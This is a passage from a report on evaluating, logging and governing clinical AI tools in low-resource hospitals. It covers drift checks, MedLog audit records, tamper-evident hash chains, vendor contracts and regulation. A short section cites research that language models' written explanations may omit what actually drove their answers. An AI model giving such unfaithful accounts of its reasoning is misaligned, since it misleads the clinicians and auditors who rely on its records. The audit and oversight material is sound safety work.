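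A side-by-side test requires the vendor to let both versions run at once, but it needs little chart review. The doctors read only the charts on which the versions disagree, because patients whom both flag, or neither flags, don't affect which version catches more sepsis. For example, over two weeks the new version might flag 40 patients whom the old one doesn't, five of them with sepsis, while the old version flags 30 whom the new one doesn't, two of them with sepsis. The doctors would read 70 charts, which takes about 12 hours, and find that the new version caught three more septic patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the test would have revealed a disastrous update.

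Checking for the simplest faults first makes sense. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes testers who began by checking whether a product met its basic requirements. They found a missing warning label and coloured markings that were hard to see on the black-and-white monitors used for mammograms. The developer fixed both, and the testers checked again before measuring accuracy. Accuracy fell short of their standard, and over the next month the developer added training data and altered several parts of the model. After changes that large, earlier results are weak evidence of how the product performs, and a hospital using it would need to start its testing again.

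To check a language-model adviser for drift, the hospital can keep 50 written cases with answers its doctors have agreed on. A clerk runs each case three times every month and after any announced update, because the tool's answers vary between runs. The doctors then review each case that the tool used to get right and now gets wrong in at least two of the three runs, since an average score could hide those cases.

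## Keeping records that can be audited

When a patient dies and a tool's advice may have contributed, the example hospital's stop rules require two doctors to review the case. They need to know what data the tool had, which version was running, what it showed, who saw it and when, and what that person did next. A decision record stores this information. Without one, the doctors depend on what a nurse can remember, perhaps weeks later, about one of about five alerts on a shift.

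The ordinary patient record was not designed for auditing an AI tool. It contains vital signs, test results and treatment, but if somebody later corrects a temperature, the chart may show the corrected value and not the one the tool used. Electronic record systems also log who opened a chart and when, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs don't capture the use of AI models. The log might show that a nurse opened the chart at 22:01, but not whether she saw a risk of 24%, a risk of 4% or no score at all.

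The clinician's reasons are often missing too. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe prototype software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect. They note that when clinicians review AI suggestions, the only trace is whatever the record system logs, which usually leaves out why the clinician agreed or disagreed.

### The MedLog protocol

Noori and colleagues used the MedLog protocol to follow the models in Bern, New York, San Diego and Ho Chi Minh City. They based it on syslog, the standard format in which computers and network devices report events to a central server. Each time an AI model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields.

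| Field | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Header | Times, a unique record number and the version of MedLog |
| Model | The model's name and version |
| User | The person or program that ran the model |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or a reference to them |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate steps, such as text the model looked up |
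| Outputs | What the model produced for the clinician or patient |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | The user's rating or comments |

The software builds each record from successive messages. The first, sent when the model starts, contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same record number and add the output, the feedback and the outcome, which may not be known for days. If the model crashes, the first message remains, so an investigator can tell whether the tool failed or rated the patient as low risk. The software should send these messages in the background so that a slow log doesn't delay an alert.

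MedLog has two levels of detail: compact records for routine monitoring, and detailed ones that also keep the intermediate steps. A hospital could keep detailed records of everything during a pilot or after an update, then only for a random sample or for risky cases. It could also delete the detailed parts sooner than the summaries. But keeping details only for risky cases makes the records better suited to studying problems that somebody has already recognized, and can hide a slow decline in performance on ordinary cases. Deleting raw data too soon can also lose results, as happened at the second trust in the British monitoring simulation.

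For hospitals with few resources, Noori and colleagues suggest starting with just the header, model and outputs. These are enough to count alerts and notice a new model version, but not to investigate a death, because they leave out the tool's inputs and what staff did. Even the full protocol has no field for who saw an alert and when. If the software runs automatically, the user field may contain only the name of a program, so the hospital has to add the name of the nurse who received the alert.

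### A pilot with tetanus patients in Vietnam

The MedLog pilot whose setting most resembled an under-resourced hospital took place in intensive care at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. Fifteen patients with tetanus wore a sensor that measured the pulse in a finger and sent the readings by Bluetooth to a bedside tablet. The tablet passed them to an ordinary laptop that ran the AI model. Over 289 days the pilot produced 3,406 records, or about 12 a day. Clinicians added their own assessment to 1,105 of them.

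As the disease became more severe, clinicians more often judged that the alerts reflected a real worsening, but they were also more likely to ignore alerts about patients in the most severe grade. They may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill. The records show when nobody responded to an alert, but they don't include the reason.

The stored readings also made it possible to check some of the clinicians' judgements later. One clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts in the six hours before a patient reached the most severe grade. The pulse in these alerts was about 137 beats a minute, closer to the 142 in alerts the clinician had confirmed than to the 126 in false alarms. If the log had stored only "dismissed", all five would have counted as false alarms.

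The pilot shows that a tablet and a laptop are enough to keep such records, but it doesn't show that ward staff can maintain them. An Oxford University research unit ran the pilot, and the alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients. The analysis of clinicians' responses covered only 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were available. At night, 39.8% of alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day, so the analysis leaves out many of the alerts with the highest predicted probabilities.

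The software also created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so if a patient deteriorated while the model predicted a low risk, the log had no record of that prediction. A hospital that wants to find missed cases has to store every score.

### A minimal decision record

The example hospital keeps one record for each visit. The software fills in most of it, and the nurse adds her own judgement, her action and a reason. This is the complete record for an invented patient who died.

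| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visit | 2026-08748, opened 14 March 2026 at 21:52 |
| Tool | Sepsis alert, version 3.2, settings 5 |
| Nurse's own judgement, 21:55 | Infection not suspected |
| Inputs, 21:58 | Age 67; temperature 37.4 °C; pulse 104; breathing rate 22; blood pressure 118/70; oxygen 95%; white-cell count and lactate missing |
| First score, 21:58 | 24%, above the 20% threshold |
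| Shown to | Nurse 07, by phone at 21:58; opened at 22:01 |
| Action, 22:06 | Repeated vital signs: temperature 37.2 °C, pulse 92, breathing rate 18. Alert dismissed, no doctor called |
| Override reason | Examined the patient, no sign of infection |
| New input, 00:40 | White-cell count 19.4 (normal is about 4 to 11) |
| Second score, 00:40 | 57%; not shown, because settings 5 mute repeat alerts until 05:58 |
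| Outcome, added 16 March | Doctor called at 03:10, antibiotics at 03:35, died 15 March at 14:20. Chart review: sepsis |
| Feedback, added 16 March | Nurse 07: "Pulse settled after she had rested. No second alert." |

The patient's family has heard, correctly, that the computer gave a warning and a nurse dismissed it. But the record shows that the nurse reached the patient in time, measured the vital signs again and found that they had improved. The tool had no blood results at that point, and its predicted risk was only slightly above the threshold. She followed the procedure, so the hospital should not discipline her.

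The more serious failure came at 00:40. The blood result arrived and the predicted risk rose to 57%, but the software sent no alert because it was muting repeat alerts for eight hours. Nobody called a doctor for another two and a half hours. The reviewing doctors can't tell from the record whether an alert at 00:40 would have saved the patient, but they know the muting rule needs fixing. The hospital could let an alert through whenever the predicted risk has risen sharply.

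The reviewers will also want to know who decided on the mute. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend recording such decisions in the same log as the technical events, with the approver's name, the reason and any conditions. At the example hospital, this takes one line per change. The line for settings 5 might record that the head nurse asked for the mute on 2 February because of repeat alerts, and that the medical director approved it for three months.

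Because every visit has a record, the hospital can search for other patients with a muted score above 50%. It can also use the stored inputs to estimate how much harm a fault could have done. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital admission. Noori and colleagues report that in 2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a change in one blood test, caused by a new testing kit. The researchers then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected test would have changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point in only about 1% of patients.

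### Storage

A record like the one above takes up about 5 kilobytes, even with some room for repeat scores. For 43,800 visits a year, the hospital needs

43,800 × 5 kilobytes = 219,000 kilobytes

or about 220 megabytes. Ten years of records would fit on the cheapest memory stick, though the hospital should encrypt them and keep a second copy in another building.

Noori and colleagues give a far higher estimate for MedLog, from gigabytes to terabytes a day per hospital. That may be realistic for a large hospital that logs many tools in detail, but one alert needs much less. Their Bern pilot saved a record for each patient every five minutes, 223,840 in all. At 5 kilobytes each, those records would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. The Bern team also stored references to data already in the hospital's database instead of copying them.

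Storing references instead of copies matters most for images. If the example hospital took 40 X-rays a day at 10 megabytes each, copying them into the log would add 146 gigabytes a year. Recording each image's identifier is enough, as long as nobody deletes or replaces the original.

### Paper notes and unreliable power

Some hospitals run a tool on a tablet or phone while staff write their notes on paper. The device can then store the tool's part of the record while the nurse writes hers by hand. Noori and colleagues don't describe a paper version, but a bound book with numbered pages would be enough. For each alert, the nurse writes the time, the visit number, the score, the repeated vital signs, her staff number, what she did and the number for her reason. She also copies the score and time into the patient's notes, because the book stays at the triage desk.

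Fourteen alerts a day, at half a minute each, take about 43 hours a year. The book can't replace the device's records because it omits patients who had no alert.

MedLog allows a device to save records in its own memory and send them when the network returns. The device should save the first message before it calculates a score, so that a power cut leaves an unfinished record instead of none. It should also number its records in order, so that a jump from 311 to 315 reveals three missing records. The device's clock can be wrong after a long power cut, so the nurse checks it against the wall clock at the start of each shift and writes any difference in the book. She also notes when the tool stopped and restarted, so that a reviewer doesn't take a gap in alerts to mean that no patients were sick.

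### Checking whether anyone has changed the record

After a death, people may have a reason to alter a record. For example, managers who want to blame the nurse could change "not shown" to "shown" beside the second score. A method called hash chaining can make such a change detectable.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard method called SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes. The codes below are invented and have four characters each.

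| Entry | Text | Code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert dismissed at 22:06 | START | 7F2A |
| 2 | Second score 57%, not shown | 7F2A | B310 |
| 3 | Doctor called at 03:10 | B310 | 4C9E |

1. The software calculates the first code from the text of entry 1 and a fixed starting word.
2. It copies that code into entry 2, then calculates a new code from the text of entry 2 and the copied code together.
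3. It does the same for every later entry, so each code depends on everything before it.
4. To check the log, anyone with the program calculates all the codes again and compares them with the stored ones.

If a manager changes entry 2 to "shown", its recalculated code might be E58D. But the stored code is still B310, which entry 3 also contains, so the check fails at entry 2. To correct a mistake or record an outcome, staff add a new entry that refers to the old one.

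In a test outside live care, Wu and colleagues used their prototype to verify a chain of 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds on one workstation. At one entry per visit, the example hospital would take more than two years to produce that many.

A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries are true. If a nurse records an examination that never happened, the chain preserves the false statement. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

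It also doesn't stop someone with full control of the computer from changing entry 2 and recalculating every later code. They could also delete the last 20 entries, which would leave a shorter chain with no errors. Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short, but this is true only if the auditor knows where the chain should end.

Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest code regularly to an outside witness, keep its records in storage that can't be overwritten, and give whoever oversees the system a read-only copy. They don't think a single hospital needs a blockchain. The example hospital could text the latest code and the number of entries to the district health office every evening. If anyone later altered or deleted entries made before that text, the chain would no longer match it. A hospital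 that can't set this up could still print the week's records and have two people sign them.

### Extra records for language models

A sepsis score depends on a dozen or so numbers, but a language model's advice depends on all the text it receives. Some of that text is invisible to the clinician, such as the vendor's standing instructions about what to look for. The log for a language-model adviser therefore needs:

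- the full prompt, including the vendor's instructions and the clinician's note as it stood at that moment
- any text the software looked up, such as a page of a treatment guideline
- the settings that control how long and how varied the replies are
- the model's exact version, or the name and date if the supplier gives no version
- every reply, and which parts the clinician accepted or changed

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with an imagined health system whose AI tool drafts notes and follow-up plans. Months after the tool is introduced, the safety office finds a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results nobody followed up in time. To learn whether the drafts left out the follow-up, the office must know which version of the tool and which instructions were in use at each visit, and how often doctors accepted a draft with few edits. In many organizations,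 this information is scattered across the vendor's documents, configuration files and old emails.

A record that keeps only the model's last reply can hide dangerous advice given earlier. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 96 past admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, giving AI systems only the evidence available at each point. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for a set of American admissions. Another language model rated the decisions, and physicians rated a sample to calibrate the results. No patient received the advice, so these figures measure potential harm.

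The researchers also corrected the systems' first errors and let the systems continue. A detailed correction fixed 73.6% of the errors, but in 30.2% of corrected runs the system soon gave new advice that was potentially unsafe. A hospital should therefore keep logging after a clinician corrects the model.

Many models can also produce a written explanation of how they reached an answer, which MedLog can store among the internal artifacts. These explanations can help reviewers find faults, such as a mention of a potassium of 7.1 when the laboratory reported 4.1. But the model generates the explanation too, and it may leave out what actually influenced the answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Turpin and colleagues, *Language models don't always say what they think*.

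Suppose an AI tool recommends a malaria test and gives the child's fever as the reason. The recommendation may actually have come from a line in the vendor's instructions to consider malaria in every child. With the full prompt, the settings and access to the same model version, an auditor can remove the fever from the note and run the prompt ten times. If the model still recommends the test every time, the fever was not necessary for that advice, which the stored explanation alone would not have shown.

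### Privacy and staff surveillance

A complete log contains sensitive information about every patient. The example hospital reduces the risk by using visit numbers instead of names, restricting who can open the log and recording each time someone opens it. A log for a language model is harder to protect because a clinician's note may mention the patient's name, a violent husband or an HIV test.

Noori and colleagues suggest storing any AI output that affects care in the patient record and putting only a reference to it in MedLog. In the United States, this could keep the log outside the legal medical record, which would limit how many people see it. But a family that requested the chart might learn that the tool gave a score of 24% and not that the software muted a later alert. The hospital should therefore put a short summary of the alerts, including muted ones, in the chart. Noori and colleagues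 would also like patients to be able to download records of the AI tools used in their care.

Staff, meanwhile, worry that a manager could use logged times to rank nurses. The record above, for example, shows that Nurse 07 took three minutes to open an alert and eight to decide. Such times are weak evidence of who gives better care. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimize surveillance of workers.

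Ranking would also damage the data. If managers reward fast responses, nurses will learn to open the alert at once and see the patient later. The log would then show an improvement that patients don't experience.

The log should let reviewers trace each entry to a staff member, because after a death they need to ask the right nurse what happened. The example hospital records staff numbers, and one senior nurse keeps the list of matching names. She reveals a name only when a particular case is under review or the law requires it. The hospital should agree on these rules with staff before the tool goes live, and let them see who has opened the log.

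### When vendors withhold data

A vendor may refuse to provide the inputs or scores required for a complete record. It has some reason to refuse, since a competitor with enough pairs of inputs and outputs could imitate the model.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a compromise in which the vendor keeps the details and gives the hospital a signed reference to each record and a hash of its contents. If the vendor later has to disclose a record, the hospital can check whether it has been altered. But the reference is useless if the vendor deletes the record or goes out of business, and it doesn't help a doctor who needs an answer the same day.

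Meanwhile, the hospital can save the vital signs and test results from its own system at the time of each alert, and the nurse can write down or photograph what the screen showed. These records won't show which values the tool used, but they can show what information was available. If the vendor won't let the hospital store the scores, the hospital can't run a silent trial or investigate a death properly, which is a good reason to choose another product.

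### Records that nobody reads

A log does little good if nobody looks at it. Noori and colleagues say a hospital needs a named owner for its log and a set routine for reviewing it. At the example hospital, the weekly readers already use the records to review overrides, and the clerk can take the alert counts from the same records.

To check that the records are complete, a doctor could pick one visit at random each month and try to reconstruct it from them in 15 minutes, which adds up to three hours a year. If the doctor can't tell who saw an alert, the hospital can fix the gap before a patient's family needs to know.

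Even a well-kept log misses AI tools that the hospital doesn't know about. If a junior doctor asks a chatbot on a personal phone about a drug dose, MedLog won't record it. Reviewers of a serious event should therefore ask staff whether they used any other AI tool, and the hospital should make it safe for them to say yes.

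## Who is responsible and who can do the work

Every task described so far needs an owner, but few hospitals have named one. Owens and colleagues call this gap a "responsibility vacuum". Many people could look after an AI tool, but each tends to think it is somebody else's job.

### Why monitoring falls to nobody

Owens and colleagues interviewed ten clinical informaticists (specialists in hospitals' clinical software), five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. All but two worked in the United States, and all did some academic research, so the study mostly describes institutions with far more staff than an under-resourced hospital. Even there, the researchers found no well-funded, structured plan for maintaining AI tools. One informatics chief at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the first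 improvement was a yearly check of each tool.

The interviewees gave different reasons for leaving the work to others. A machine-learning researcher doubted that people who build models should also have to make sure the models work well in hospitals. Computer scientists said hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old systems running. Clinicians see the tool's output every day but lack the time and training to measure its accuracy. A legal expert compared relying on clinicians to sending off a whole football team except the goalkeeper. Developers may know how a model performs at a large academic centre but not at a small clinic in southern Idaho.

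A pattern of harm is also hard for any one person to see. A nurse may notice that a tool was wrong about a middle-aged Muslim woman, and another nurse may notice the same kind of error months later. Unless someone collects both reports, each error looks like an isolated mistake.

Owens and colleagues argue that ignorance can also benefit an institution, because courts don't always hold it liable for harm it says it never knew about. But interviews can't establish motives, and the quotations are at least as consistent with a simpler explanation, that people knew models deteriorate but were afraid of being left behind and had other work to do. In a small hospital, lack of time alone is probably a sufficient explanation.

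Most of the proposed remedies come from other fields. One interviewee wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with fixed checks every three months. Another pointed to the US rules for medical laboratories (CLIA). Under these rules, a laboratory must check a test locally even if the regulator has approved it, and inspectors visit. A named director can delegate the work but remains responsible for the results. A third suggestion was a new, well-paid post for maintaining models, which a hospital with a margin of 1% or 2% is unlikely to create.

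One computer scientist preferred a broad team, partly because its members can "share the blame together" if something goes wrong. A team includes nurses and patients who would otherwise have no say. But shared blame can easily leave no one responsible again, so the laboratory model, which needs one accountable person and no new department, seems a better fit for a small hospital.

### A named person for each task

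Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a clinical owner, who knows the clinical work, and a technology owner, who knows the software. A hospital needs its own technology owner even if the vendor maintains the product. Some health systems give this role to someone on the IT staff. At the example hospital, the senior emergency doctor could be the clinical owner and the IT technician the technology owner, with the medical director accountable for both.

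The hours below are estimates for one sepsis alert and exclude the time nurses spend answering alerts. Most come from the invented workloads in earlier sections, but those for records, restarts and vendor contact are guesses.

| Task | Who does it | Estimated hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before go-live (123 hours, spread over the first year) | senior emergency doctor and a colleague | 10 |
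| Override review | head nurse and senior emergency doctor | 9 |
| Drift checks that need chart reading | a second doctor | 10 |
| Drift checks on inputs and alert counts | records clerk | 3 |
| Check that the tool is running | triage nurse on duty | 2 |
| Backups, access to the log and a monthly test of the records | IT technician, with a doctor | 2 |
| Switching off, restarts and drills | any nurse may switch off; medical director approves restarts | 3 |
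| Vendor contact and updates | IT technician | 4 |

The work takes a total of about 43 hours a month in the first year, or a quarter of a full-time job. This falls to about 35 hours a month in later years if the only testing is 12 hours for each of two updates a year. Doctors do more than half of the first year's work and spend nearly all of that time reading charts.

Staff time also limits how many tools a hospital can run safely. Three tools of this kind would take about 130 hours a month, which is most of a full-time post that the hospital doesn't have. Some of the work would overlap, but a hospital that can find only 40 hours a month should probably choose one tool and look after it properly.

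The people who chose a tool should not be the only ones who judge it. Joyce and colleagues recommend separate teams for running a tool and overseeing it, with no shared members if possible. The example hospital can't staff two teams, but the medical director can decide whether the tool goes live after hearing the results from a doctor who had no part in the purchase.

Larger systems use more elaborate arrangements. Bryan Health, a US system that Joyce and colleagues describe, has five groups covering clinical work, IT and security, law, quality and data, and each asks its own 12 questions about a proposed tool. A small hospital would struggle with 60 questions, but it could copy Bryan's first step of deciding whether a product needs a full review. Software that drafts staff rotas, for example, needs less scrutiny than a sepsis alert.

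Staff also leave. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees described training junior engineers who then took better-paid jobs elsewhere. Each role therefore needs a deputy, and the hospital needs a list of its AI tools with each tool's version, purpose and owners. When an owner resigns, the medical director reassigns the role before that person's last day.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says the evidence that someone oversees a tool is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation and a record of what happened. An organization chart alone is not enough. The example hospital's override procedure and stop rules already supply most of the evidence IAPP lists.

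### Where to get help

Some tasks are beyond any small hospital. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a silent trial of a children's sepsis model that Duke University's innovation institute built. The model had looked accurate on old records, with an AUROC of 0.86 in the most recent set. On live patients it gave 30 alarms a day instead of the expected two and flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

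A clerk could have noticed that, but it took specialists to trace the cause to label leakage, meaning that the training data had revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict. When they retrained the model without one processing step, its AUROC on old records fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.48 to 0.01. The retrained model still ranked children fairly well, but nearly all of its alerts would have been wrong.

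A small hospital therefore needs help mainly with diagnosing and repairing faults, and with running tests that require more patients than it has. The comparison below is a general judgement, and individual helpers will differ.

| Helper | Cost to the hospital | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | often included in the licence | low | every customer |
| Larger hospital | low if it lends staff time | fairly high, unless it helped to build the tool | a few neighbours |
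| Regional or national service | low if taxes pay for it | high, unless it also promotes the tool | potentially every hospital |
| University | low while a grant lasts | fairly high, but it may prefer work it can publish | a few study sites |
| Donor | low while the project lasts | mixed, since the donor may have chosen the tool | selected sites |

The vendor is the easiest party to reach. Nearly 80% of the US hospitals in Nong's study got predictive models from their health record vendor, and she told Healthcare Dive that these vendors could do a lot to help hospitals use the models safely. A vendor can also see a fault at one hospital and warn the others. But it has a commercial reason to call a disappointing result a local problem, so the hospital should keep its own counts.

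A larger hospital can lend people who have done the work before, but its methods may not transfer. Duke's team ran between 389 and 1,034 data quality checks for three of its projects. Nobody at the example hospital could do that, and Duke's manual would be little use without Duke's staff. The larger hospital could help more by reading a sample of charts or explaining an odd result over the phone.

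The Health AI Partnership, a US coalition that includes Duke Health and the Mayo Clinic, offers several of these kinds of help. It had more than 22 member organizations and partners in June 2025, according to Balu and Hasan. It publishes free guides, including one on whether a tool could widen health inequities, though using that one takes expertise, technology and staff time, according to the slides. Its Practice Network gives safety-net providers one-to-one help with buying, testing and introducing AI tools. North Country HealthCare, the Arizona clinic network with the unreliable Wi-Fi, was among the first to join.

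The Practice Network was working with five providers when Healthcare Dive reported on it in 2025, while hundreds of US community health centres may need such support. One-to-one help can therefore be organized, but the network has not shown that it can reach most of the hospitals that need it. There seem to be no published results on whether its members' tools became safer.

Governments have closed similar gaps before. Under a 2009 US law, regional centres helped small practices, community health centres and critical access hospitals install electronic records. The US also funds 12 regional and two national centres that advise providers on telehealth. A similar service for AI could employ analysts whom no single hospital could afford. If ten hospitals shared one full-time analyst, each would get about 16 hours a month, enough to handle inputs, alert counts and updates. Doctors would still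 have to read the charts, unless the service also paid for readers or pooled the monitoring across hospitals, as the British FAMOS study tried to do.

In poorer countries, a donor often fills this role. Médecins Sans Frontières supported the tuberculosis screening in Tondo, Manila, and few public hospitals could have done the same work alone. A hospital that joins such a programme should ask at the start who will pay the technicians and reset the threshold once the donor leaves.

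Uganda plans to build Smart Triage into the health ministry's own record system, an arrangement that may last longer. Many hospitals could then share the cost of upkeep, but a faulty update would also reach all of them at once.

### What to put in the contract

A hospital can't store scores or test an update if the vendor doesn't allow it, so it should settle both points before signing the contract. AHRQ advises hospitals to consider how open a vendor is about its data sources, updates and limits on use. Joyce and colleagues add that vendors should highlight any version change that could affect patient safety. The terms below are more specific than this advice, and their time limits are suggestions.

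| Term | What the hospital asks for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and logs | every score with its time, inputs and software version, in a file the hospital can keep and open without the vendor | silent trial, drift checks, reviews after a death |
| Trial period | the right to run the tool with its output hidden before the full fee is due | local evaluation |
| Notice of updates | 30 days' written notice of what will change, with the vendor's test results | retesting |
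| Delay or refusal | the right to stay on the old version for 90 days, to refuse an update that fails the local test, and to go back | stop rules |
| Test results | results from similar hospitals, and freedom to share its own | comparison with other sites |
| Faults elsewhere | a warning within two working days if another customer finds a dangerous fault | early switching off |
| Exit | no penalty if the tool misses agreed criteria, and a full copy of the records | leaving a product that doesn't work |

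A hospital's right to refuse an update has limits, because the update may close a security hole and a vendor can't support old versions forever. With a language-model adviser, the vendor may rent the model from another company that withdraws it on a fixed date. The hospital can then ask for early notice and a period in which the old and new models run side by side. Urgent security fixes can be installed immediately, as long as the vendor says whether they affect the scores.

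The freedom to share results is easy to overlook. If ten hospitals each find 12 missed cases but their contracts forbid them to tell one another, nobody learns that the tool missed 120 in total.

A small hospital with one supplier has little power to insist on these terms. Several hospitals that buy together have more power, and a ministry or regional authority can write the terms into every purchase. If a hospital negotiates alone and can secure only two terms, access to scores and notice of updates are probably the most useful, because most of the checks depend on them.

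### European Union law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes the most detailed duties on hospitals. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes triaging emergency patients. Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A triage score could fall into both groups, so a hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. A system already on the market or in use by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities, such as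 public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the Act's rules for deployers, lists what a hospital will have to do:

- follow the vendor's instructions, and give oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it
- make sure the input data are relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls them
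- monitor the tool, and suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the hospital controls them
- tell staff about the tool before using it, and tell patients when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them

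If the Act requires a system to be registered, a public authority must also check that it is in the EU's register and must not use it if it isn't. Public institutions also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German technology association.

Most of these duties match tasks the example hospital already does, but the assessment, the register and the notices would be new. Six months is too short a time to keep its logs, because a family may complain a year after a death. Keeping ten years of records costs almost nothing.

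The hospital's duty under the Act covers logs only as far as the hospital controls them. A contract that leaves all the logs with the vendor therefore reduces that duty, but it also leaves the hospital unable to investigate a death.

Vendors have the heavier obligations. They must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and monitor the system's performance after sale. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit because the medical device rules already give equal protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

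Since the July changes, deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. The changes also allow deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to look for bias. Much of the other relief, such as simpler quality management, is for small and medium-sized companies, so it can help a small vendor but does little for a poor public hospital.

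### Rules in the United States and elsewhere

In the United States, several agencies share oversight of these tools, an arrangement Joyce and colleagues call fragmented and often confusing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support for clinicians if, among other conditions, the software doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that reads X-rays therefore falls under FDA regulation, while some language-model tools that advise clinicians may not. The FDA loosened its guidance on decision support in January 2026.

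Another federal rule requires developers of certified record software to disclose information about their algorithms to hospitals that buy the software, as Balu and Hasan note. The government proposed dropping much of that requirement in December 2025, so hospitals should ask for the same information in their contracts. The most direct duty on hospitals comes from a 2024 anti-discrimination rule, which requires those that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from their decision tools.

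The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance is voluntary and covers governance, monitoring after go-live and confidential reporting of safety events. Joyce and colleagues point out that these events include degraded performance and near misses. A hospital that follows the guidance would therefore report a failed drift check even if no patient was harmed.

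England's approach is closest to the laboratory model. Its standard for organizations that deploy health software, DCB0160, requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The organization keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case before the software goes live. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer. At the example hospital, one logged hazard might be that muting repeat alerts hides a rising score.

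The World Health Organization can only advise. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI in health sets out six principles, including that somebody must be answerable when a tool causes harm. The organization's instructions on calibrating tuberculosis software are more practical for a district hospital because they cover what to measure.

General laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 can apply to AI tools. The Act requires organizations to assess privacy risks before high-risk processing of personal data, and it gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A triage score that a nurse can overrule would probably satisfy the second rule. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether the score is accurate.

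| Rules | Status | Main demands on the hospital | Main demands on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports | risk management, documentation, follow-up after sale |
| US federal rules | binding | reasonable efforts against discrimination | FDA review of devices; disclosure about algorithms |
| Joint Commission guidance | voluntary | governance, monitoring, event reports | no direct duties |
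| England's standards | binding | safety officer, hazard log, safety case | the same for the product |
| WHO guidance | advice | clear responsibility, local calibration of tuberculosis software | transparency and safety |
| Kenya's data law | binding | privacy assessment, no significant decisions by machine alone | data protection |

### Whether strict duties help poor hospitals' patients

Critics of strict rules say the burden is too great for what the rules achieve. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only allowed more time. Her criticism is of the Act in general, but it is stronger for small hospitals because much of the work is the same regardless of patient numbers. At the example hospital, 43 hours of work a month comes to about 40 seconds per emergency visit.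 At a hospital with 20 visits a day, the same work would take more than four minutes per visit.

Such a hospital might go without a useful tool. If the earlier estimates are right, the sepsis alert saves about five lives a year, so each year of delay would mean about five more deaths. Delay can also make it harder to attract staff. Sendak told Healthcare Dive that a newly trained doctor may prefer an employer with an AI tool that writes up consultations, and safety-net clinics already find it hard to recruit.

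Supporters of strict duties can answer that voluntary testing has not reached these hospitals. In 2024, fewer than half of independent US hospitals with predictive AI reported testing most of their models for accuracy. The people Owens and colleagues interviewed knew that models fail but still gave monitoring a low priority. Exempting poor hospitals would also give their patients less protection than patients elsewhere, even though the tools are less likely to have been built on data from people like them.

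The disagreement depends partly on how many of the tools in these hospitals don't work, which nobody knows. If most of them help, delay is the greater danger, but if many fail unnoticed, the checks are worth the delay. No study appears to have compared patients' outcomes under strict and lenient rules.

The duties of evaluating and monitoring an AI tool don't all have to fall on the hospital. A vendor can test a new version once for all its customers. Only the hospital can name a responsible person, notice when its own inputs are missing, count its alerts and switch the tool off, but these duties take only a few hours a month. Reading charts to measure accuracy is the expensive part. A small hospital could do this through a shared service or a pooled study, provided the result meets legal requirements and somebody pays for the work.

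US laboratory regulation already exempts simple tests with little risk of error from most requirements, while laboratories that run complex tests need a qualified director and regular inspection. A similar scale for AI would require little of a hospital that uses software to plan rotas and much more of one that uses a score to decide who waits.

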